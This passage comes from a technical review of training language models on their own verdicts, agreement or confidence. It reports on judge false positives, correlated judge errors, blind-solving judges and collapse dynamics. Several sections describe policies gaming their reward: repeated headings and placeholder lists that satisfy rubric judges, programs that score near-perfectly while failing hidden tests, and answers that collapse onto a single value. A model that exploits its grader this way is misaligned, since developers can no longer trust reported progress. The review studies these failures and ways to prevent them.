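| Qwen3-4B, altered GSM8K problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

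Zhou presents the bound as a falsifiable prediction, but it follows from the definition, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the responses. What the experiments add is that the gap came close to its limit when accuracy was low. (The limits in the table use accuracy before training, so a fall in accuracy would allow a larger gap.)

A small gap doesn't mean that the judge is reliable. When the policy could reason, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap stayed small because the policy gave few wrong answers.

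### Other judges accept many of the same errors

A natural remedy is to use a different judge. Zhou used other models, none of them involved in the training, to score the 4B policy's responses from before and after it trained on its own verdicts. The last row shows a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepts a response only if all three models do. The figures come from one run, in which the panel held up better than it did on average across all three runs.

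| Judge | False-positive rate, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Unanimous panel of three | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but its acceptance rate for correct answers also fell, from about 75% to 65%.

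Requiring several judges to agree helps less than it seems to, because the judges respond to the same features. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge's false-positive rate is 0.5. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the wrong answers. In fact they accept 0.5 · 0.9³ + 0.5 · 0.1³ = 36.5%. If training then makes all the wrong answers look plausible, the panel accepts 73%. Zhou proves more generally that if every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, the panel does too, under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection.

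Training directly on the panel's verdicts confirmed this. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Using a judge from another model family reduced the problem but did not remove it. Training on Llama's verdicts alone left a gap of about 40 points, compared with 61 for the self-judge on the same test subset.

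Judges from different companies share errors even when no one has trained a policy against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses with known labels. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error equals that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. More capable judges therefore make fewer mistakes, but these are harder to catch by asking another capable judge.

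### Is the problem peculiar to self-judging?

Policies also learn to exploit judges that are separate models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult medical prompts. Both scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The difference between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure.

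One remedy is to remove a random part of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns a reward only in some steps, whereas a response that satisfies many criteria is affected less. Removing half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a scientific one.

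The medical gain is weak evidence, because two runs of a 4B policy with the same settings differed by 3.1 points. On the scientific benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with the remedy, compared with 21.5 points without it. One would expect a decline, because dropping criteria at random leaves each criterion's average share of the reward about the same, so the shortcut still earns reward, though less reliably.

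Some separate judges are much easier for a policy to exploit than others. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents to operate a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. They compared three model judges, SeekJudge, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. During training, a rule-based program checked the same attempts by inspecting the state of the computer. The table shows the changes over 75 steps for a policy based on Qwen3-VL-8B.

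| Judge used for the reward | Rise in attempts the judge accepts | Rise in attempts the program accepts | Rise the program did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

SeekJudge summarises each step of an attempt in text. It then selects individual screenshots and runs specific queries on them, so its verdict depends on evidence of what happened on the computer. Across two policies and three kinds of software, training with SeekJudge gave a test success rate 3.3 points higher than training with the rule-based program, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Part of the unconfirmed rise may also be real. In a separate check of 71 cases where a model judge and a rule disagreed, a person who did not know which verdict came from which source agreed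 with the model in 48.

### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou attributes the false acceptances to anchoring, in which a judge that sees a candidate response tends to follow its reasoning. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain left its false-positive rate at 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write its own answer on a line beginning "My answer:" before making any comparison, and accept the candidate only if the two answers matched. The candidate was in view throughout. The test had 128 problems with about 90 wrong answers, so the judge went from accepting about 64 wrong answers to accepting one. A Llama judge improved similarly, with J rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

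In a stricter version, blind solving, the judge doesn't see the candidate at all. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones on the full test set, for a J of 0.96.

The policy cannot persuade such a judge, because nothing it writes affects the judge's answer. Let s be the probability that the judge solves a problem correctly. The judge accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

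false-positive rate = (1 − s) · c ≤ 1 − s,

where c is the probability that the judge's wrong answer matches the candidate's, given that both are wrong. The judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits its false-positive rate to 0.07. The rate of 0.719 under the recompute prompt is far above this, so that judge was not comparing the candidate with an answer of its own that it had reached independently. It may have copied the candidate's mistakes while recomputing, or it may not have recomputed at all.

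Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from independence. The ordinary judge returned only a structured verdict of at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver in a later experiment with a Gemma policy could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

Blind solving also prevented false positives when Zhou used it as the training reward. In three runs of the self-judging loop, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same problems. The policy's accuracy in mathematics again stayed nearly flat.

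Developers rarely use a judge that must commit to its own answer first. Gozel (2026) examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. None of the 24 relevant configurations required the judge to commit first. Nine told it to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, which is the method that failed in Zhou's test.

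### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The GSM8K experiment gave the judge an unusual advantage. The policy had to answer without reasoning and was right about 20% of the time. The judge, which was the same model working as a blind solver, was right 93% of the time, so its answers were almost as good as an answer key. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to study low accuracy on a familiar task. In ordinary training, a policy that has trouble with a problem can already reason at length, so the judge would have no comparable advantage.

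On programming problems, where the policy did reason, the results were less favourable. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected among them, with no training. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the acceptance rate of the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 58.8 points. Making it commit to its own solution before judging increased this gap to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8B judge, committing first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points, and a 14B judge did no better.

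Gozel found both outcomes with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote 96 programs per run in 12 rounds, and each round built on the two highest-scoring programs so far. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests that the search could see. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs each.

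| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge had found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The judge's own solution was correct, so making the judge commit to it before grading exposed the fault. On the duration task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed input. One run ended with programs that had an average reward score of 0.99 but passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's own solution.

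The judge solved each task only once and used that solution for the whole run, which turned a chance mistake into a systematic error. Luck may also have helped on the interval task, since the same model solved it in only one of three separate attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and when it was the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel recommends testing in advance whether the judge can solve the task, which cost a few pence here. This requires some problems with known answers or hidden checks, but far fewer than training on an answer key would.

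Acceptance does not become inflated in every run. Zhou repeated the GSM8K loop in five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A developer could therefore see no inflation in one run and see it in the next with the same settings. Blind solving kept the false-positive rate near 0.005 in three runs, but the solver was a separate model, Qwen3-4B. One of these three runs had also shown no inflation with the ordinary judge, so only two tested whether blind solving prevents it.

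Comparing answers also works only on tasks where correct answers match. Two good essays or summaries can differ in almost every word. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that showing a judge a reference answer helps when that answer is the only acceptable one and hurts when it is one of many. A judge's own answer would have the same limitation, and it might also be wrong. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or executable tests before reading an open-ended response, but has not tried this.

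### When judge and policy make the same mistakes

The bound of 1 − s protects against persuasion but not against a shared misunderstanding. For a single problem, a blind solver accepts a correct candidate with probability s and a wrong one with probability (1 − s) · c, so

J = s − (1 − s) · c.

In the GSM8K experiment, s was 0.93 and the false-positive rate was 0.012, so c was about 0.17. When the judge was wrong, it seldom gave the same wrong answer as the policy. A model that reasons probably makes different mistakes from one that answers immediately, and a numerical problem has many possible wrong answers.

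Other models give the same wrong answer much more often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. With c = 0.6, J is 0.2 on a problem the judge solves half the time, but −0.12 on one it solves 30% of the time. On the harder problem, training would favour the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also point out that a judge grading by its own answers cannot reward a correct response to a question it gets wrong. The policy therefore cannot learn those answers from such a judge.

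Evidence about judges that do see the candidate supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check solutions with step-by-step reasoning. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the accepted solutions, which equals a(1 − a) · J/q, where q is the share accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the solutions came from another model family. Models that solved problems better also accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

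Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this is right, much of the judge's lead in the GSM8K experiment would disappear once the policy could reason too.

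In the limiting case, the judge is the current policy, solving the problem in the same way. Its answer is then one more sample from the policy, so it accepts a candidate with a probability equal to the share of the policy's samples that end in the same answer. If the policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Blind solving now rewards agreement with the policy's own answers, so its most common mistake can earn more than the right answer without a persuasive solution.

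## Why do models trained on their own agreement or confidence improve and then get worse?

If a judge solves each problem in the same way as the policy, it rewards the policy's most common answer. An agreement reward does the same without a judge, and a confidence reward favours whatever the policy already finds probable. Training on either often raises accuracy about as fast as training on an answer key does, then lowers it again. In the late stage, which researchers call collapse, the self-assigned reward stays high while accuracy or variety falls sharply.

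### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an early method from 2025, rewards agreement with the majority answer. It trains a model on the same problems it will later be tested on, without using their answers. He and colleagues report that the trained model does better than majority voting, even though its rewards are based on majority votes. On a small set of competition problems, a vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time. A vote on one problem fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, so the extra accuracy probably came from training on the other problems, which updates the same parameters.

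Average log-probability is one of several confidence rewards. In the table, pₜ is again the probability of the t-th of T tokens, and πₜ is the distribution over all possible tokens at that position. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Reward | Formula |
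|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over t of KL(U ‖ πₜ) |
| Token-level entropy | −1 × average over t of H(πₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · [log p₁ + … + log p_T] |
| Probability | p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T |
| Probability disparity | average gap between the two most probable tokens, over the tokens of the final answer |

### Each round strengthens the leading answer

He and colleagues work out what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. Only these responses get a reward, so the formula for the optimal policy gives

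new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If the new policy becomes the reference for the next round and the same answer wins the vote, the odds grow by the same factor again. With β = 1, the factor is 2.72, so an answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds.

The calculation is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts close behind at 35%, the correct answer's share falls to 21%, then 10%, then 4%.

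He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so it moves more slowly than the example. With β = 1, once p is near 1, a round that reaches its optimum shrinks the total probability of the other answers to 37% of its previous value, while a round that covers a tenth of the distance shrinks it only to 94%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had already stated a similar result in 2025.

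The proof also assumes that the reference moves with the policy. If the original model stays the reference, the optimum in the example remains at 64% no matter how many rounds follow. A fixed reference gives only weak protection at the penalties developers use, because β = 0.04 allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 70 billion.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. For each problem, the same answer won every vote over 50 steps, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5%. Their ordinary training runs used only eight samples, which makes the first assumption less likely to hold. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less probable one wins outright in 26% of votes with eight samples, but in fewer than 0.1% of votes with 1,024.

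Confidence rewards sharpen the policy in a similar way. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. They checked the model's greedy response, which always takes the most probable next token, before and after training. Its correctness changed on only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

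### How training goes wrong

He et al. trained the same small model with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on problems from three other competitions. The model improved at first, and majority-vote rewards worked as well as or better than rewards from an answer key. With further training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

They then varied the settings. The number of responses per problem and the number of updates per batch mattered most.

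| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| 32 responses per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 responses per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer responses per problem | Stable for one pass through the data, about 270 steps |
| 64 small updates per batch instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

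Larger groups make the vote more reliable, but training collapsed sooner with them. Small groups sometimes reward the second most common answer, which slows the leading answer's growth. He et al. attribute the collapse with many small updates to outdated votes, because the policy changes while the rewards stay the same. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

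The form of the collapse depended on the reward:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** led to a slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data.
- **Probability** led to very short answers. Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each score 0.11, whereas 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each score 0.006.
- **Token-level entropy and average log-probability** led to repetition. A model predicts repeated text with high confidence, so padding raises the average. If 100 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.22, adding 100 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.12.

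The starting model affects how long training lasts before it fails. With majority-vote rewards, Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while another 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse to choose models for further training, since models that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key. This test requires an answer key because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match the true ones, although they describe the test as not needing one.

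*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports the same rise and fall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two easier training sets, majority-vote rewards did about as well as true labels on held-out competition problems. On the harder DAPO training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true labels, and then fell. The self-assigned reward and the distance from the starting model both jumped at that point, despite a small KL penalty. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

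The model's reasoning can remain correct even when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed. It gave 0 as the final answer to both, and each response received the full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

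### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would help where the majority answer is right and hurt where it is wrong. This doesn't explain why wrong votes do so little harm early in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) instead examines the update from a whole batch of problems.

Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would move the parameters. In a batch of 256 problems, gradients of equal size add up to 256 times one gradient if they point the same way, but only about 16 times (the square root of 256) if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. If the gradients from correct labels share a direction and those from wrong labels don't, the correct labels mostly determine the update from a large batch.

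Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce on the same responses. They compared each update's direction with that of the answer key's update using the cosine of the angle between them, corrected for the randomness of the sampled problems. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points partly in the opposite direction. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training.

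| Reward | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Cosine with the answer key's update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

(The estimate can exceed 1 by chance.) The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so its errors pushed the update in a similar direction on every problem. At the same error rate, random flips left the update's overall direction intact, while the length rule nearly destroyed it. Errors in the majority vote behaved like random ones. Self-certainty did worse because it favours confident responses on every problem. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen sample, which on average credits each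 answer in proportion to its frequency, gave 0.961.

A problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output at ordinary batch sizes. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. This helps explain how TTRL could do better than the original model's votes.

Wilson and colleagues excluded from the comparison all problems on which the answer key gives every response the same reward, which removed 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch. This exclusion matters because every response was wrong on some of those problems. The answer key provides no training signal there, but a majority vote still reinforces the most common wrong answer.

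After 20 steps of training, the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with the answer key. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with the answer key. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more often. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They did not study the later period in which models collapse.

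### Why every problem can end with the same answer

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can earn the maximum agreement reward by giving the same answer to every problem. A policy also earns the maximum if it answers every problem correctly, or if it makes a different but consistent mistake on each. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain why training arrives at a single answer for every problem.

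Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that it does so through parameters that affect all problems at once, such as a general tendency to output a particular number. In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is how strongly v affects each problem. With three samples per vote, and p as the probability of +, the average push on the log-odds is

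F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F is positive when + is the more probable answer and negative when − is, so each problem moves toward the answer it already favours. The log-odds of problem i change at a rate proportional to

F(zᵢ)/N + λ² · (average of F over all problems).

The first term has the factor 1/N because the model trains on each problem only 1/N of the time. The second term does not, because training on any problem changes v.

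Suppose the model gives + a probability of 0.6 on half of the problems and gives − a probability of 0.6 on the other half. The two halves push v by +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If v then moves slightly toward + by chance, so that the probabilities become 0.62 for + on the first half and 0.58 for − on the second, the pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039, and v moves further toward +. If the probabilities had started at 0.9, a similar shift would change the pushes to about +0.062 and −0.080, which would move v back. A shared bias therefore grows while the probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks when they are closer to 0 or 1.

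This creates a race. Each problem's own parameter makes the model more confident and so ends the dangerous period, but this takes longer when there are more problems. Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the shared bias wins:

critical N ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² · log[F*/F₀]).

Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F₀ is the initial push on each problem, and F* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. A numerator of about 2.6 fitted the simulation results across many settings. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the formula gives a critical number of about 510 problems, and the change occurred at 536 in simulations. Doubling λ would reduce the critical number to about a quarter of its value. In simulations with more problems than the critical number, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with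 the same answer.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. With majority-vote rewards, larger training sets made collapse more common. A version of the network in which no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, collapse returned, and nearly every run collapsed when the parameter's effect was strong enough. This supports the proposed cause, at least in a small network.

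The theory is less accurate at predicting when a network will collapse. Predictions from the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Training changes how strongly problems affect each other, and a network has many shared directions rather than one. Rewarding the network for keeping its two answers balanced across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance as another shared pattern became dominant. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

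### Where training stays stable

The size of the training set affects whether language models collapse, too. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of the DAPO dataset. Subsets of 32 and 128 problems caused no collapse, but subsets of 512 or more consistently did. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held in three repetitions.

Every run processed 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, which had 32 problems, about 38 times in the set of 512, and about once in the set of 16,384. This fits Ding's account, because seeing a problem often quickly makes the model confident on it. Once all responses to a problem agree, that problem produces no further GRPO updates. Shafayat et al. think this is probably why test-time training is stable. Training on 32 problems also moved the policy only about half as far from the starting model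 as training on 512 did, according to He et al.

TTRL therefore tends not to cause general collapse when the test set is small. Training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on a separate competition, and accuracy didn't later fall. In an experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy on other problems improved even though nearly all the initial majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong by design. After 100 steps, however, the majority answers to all 32 were wrong, so a small set doesn't ensure correct labels.

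For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set. One per cent of DAPO was enough for this, and accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed collapse, which agrees with Ding's finding that confident models resist a shared bias. The researchers could select these problems without an answer key by choosing those where the largest share of the model's answers agreed.

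Their third remedy collects votes once, from the original model, and uses them as fixed labels. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem then loses reward, because the labels differ between problems. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updated votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, produced much less of the update that the answer key would have produced.

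*Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on rephrased versions of each question. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training, while the new method's votes stayed accurate. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording. But a policy that answered 0 to everything would still match the majority in both votes, so the method does not remove this collapsed solution.

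A model that judges its own answers can avoid collapse when checking is easier than solving, although prompted verdicts can become inflated on other tasks. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on the Countdown puzzle, with each model checking its own expressions. Training on these verdicts gave higher accuracy than training on average log-probability. At around step 200, the share of correct verdicts dropped as the policy found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted, but it then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two grading prompts. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

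### Does a proof that self-rewarding works contradict this?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a positive result about repeated training on self-assigned rewards. The paper presents the result as an explanation for the success of self-rewarding models such as that of Yuan and colleagues, but the reward in the proof is the log-probability of the whole response, not a grade the model gives its own response.

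With this reward, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π(y) · e^(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If three responses start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the first rises to 46%, 58% and then 73% over three rounds. This again sharpens the distribution, but more slowly than a majority vote does, because the second response also gets a fairly high reward.

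The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own most probable response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

[1/(γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((R − 1)/2)].

Here n is the number of response pairs in each of R rounds, and κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the top response's initial probability. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

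- The top response to every prompt has at least probability c in every round, with c above zero.
- Its log-probability always exceeds that of the second most probable response by at least γ, also above zero.
- The set of models that training can reach contains the optimal policy.
- The KL penalty is weak, with β no larger than about 1/√n.

Neither these assumptions nor the conclusion concerns correctness. A policy that answered 0 to every problem with near certainty would satisfy the bound. The two results are therefore compatible. Fu and colleagues prove that the policy becomes sure of its top response, and He and colleagues show that this helps only if that response is right. The accounts conflict in interpretation, because Fu and colleagues describe the process as self-correction that protects against collapse, although their theorem doesn't rule out collapse onto a wrong answer.

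They also conclude that repeated rounds remove the effect of a poor starting model, because the second term, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially. But the quality of the starting model still matters through c, which is the lowest probability over all rounds, including the start. This definition also means that κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

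For long responses, c is tiny. If the top response has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its total probability is about 7 in a trillion. The bound is then uninformative until n exceeds roughly 100 billion pairs. The theorem also assumes that all responses have the same length, so it excludes the drift toward short answers that He and colleagues saw with the probability reward.

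## Do soft preference labels reduce the harm from wrong self-judgements?

With hard labels, a model judging its own responses must pick one as better even when it scores them almost equally, and DPO then trains on that choice as if it were certain. A soft label instead gives the probability p that response A is better than response B. This can limit how far a wrong judgement moves the policy, though it doesn't correct the judgement. The benefit depends largely on whether p is closer to one half for the pairs that the model judges wrongly.

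### How a soft label changes the update

The usual soft-label loss mixes the DPO losses for the two possible orders:

loss = −p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h).

With h again as the margin in favour of A, the push toward A is

p · (1 − σ(h)) − (1 − p) · σ(h) = p − σ(h).

Hard labels that are wrong at a rate of 1 − p give this push only when averaged over many independent labels. A soft label gives it on every pass, even if the judge has labelled the pair only once. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), a paper on models that handle both text and images, uses an update of the same form to allow for errors in a reward model.

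The push reaches zero when σ(h) = p, which happens at h = log[p/(1 − p)].

| Label p | Push at h = 0 | Push at h = 1 | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 2.94 |
| 1 (hard) | 0.50 | 0.27 | none |

If A is the worse response, a hard label keeps pushing the policy toward it throughout training. With a label of 0.6, the push starts a fifth as strong and falls to zero when the margin reaches 0.41. With β = 0.1, that margin still multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by about 58. At p = 0.5, the pair has no effect on the policy at first, but if training on other pairs opens a margin, the loss pulls it back to zero.

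Soft labels also change how much each pair counts relative to the others. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, giving its preferred response a probability of 0.95 in half of them and 0.55 in the other half, and is right exactly that often. It then misranks 25 of the confident pairs and 225 of the doubtful ones. With hard labels, every pair initially pushes the policy equally hard, and 25% of the total push is in the wrong direction. With soft labels, the initial push is 0.45 for each confident pair and 0.05 for each doubtful one, so the wrong share falls to 9%. Giving every pair the judge's average accuracy of 0.75 would still limit the final margin between the two responses, but the wrong share would stay at 25% because a uniform label shrinks every push equally.

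### Getting the probability from a judge

One way to estimate p is to sample several verdicts on a pair and take the share that favour A. This estimate is coarse unless the developers sample many verdicts. If the judge would favour A 90% of the time, three verdicts all agree in 73% of cases, which makes the label hard again. With ten verdicts and a true share of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, so it can't reliably distinguish a slight preference from a tie.

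The probability that the judge gives to its verdict token provides the same information in one pass. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, asked a model whether a response was suitable, with "Yes" or "No" as the only answers, and computed

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. This scoring method was compared on RewardBench with the five-point rubric of the original self-rewarding method, and a pair counted as correct only if the better response scored strictly higher.

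| Judge | Correct with P(Yes) | Correct with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 49.8% |

The rubric's figures are low partly because small models often gave both responses the same score, and a tie counted as a failure. The probability depends on using the right prompt for each kind of task, and a prompt meant for another kind lowered Qwen's accuracy from 77.7% to 58.4%. On mathematics, the 1B Llama model got 88% of the pairs right and the 8B model got 55%, which makes it doubtful that the score measures mathematical correctness.

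Garg and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on its own scores. For each of 4,000 prompts, they used the highest-scoring of four responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The average over five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4. Training on rubric scores instead lowered it to 48.0, and training on an outside reward model's preferences lowered it to 53.1. Each figure comes from a single run with 500 examples per benchmark, so the 0.9-point gain is weak evidence, but the drop with rubric scores is larger, at 5.5 points.

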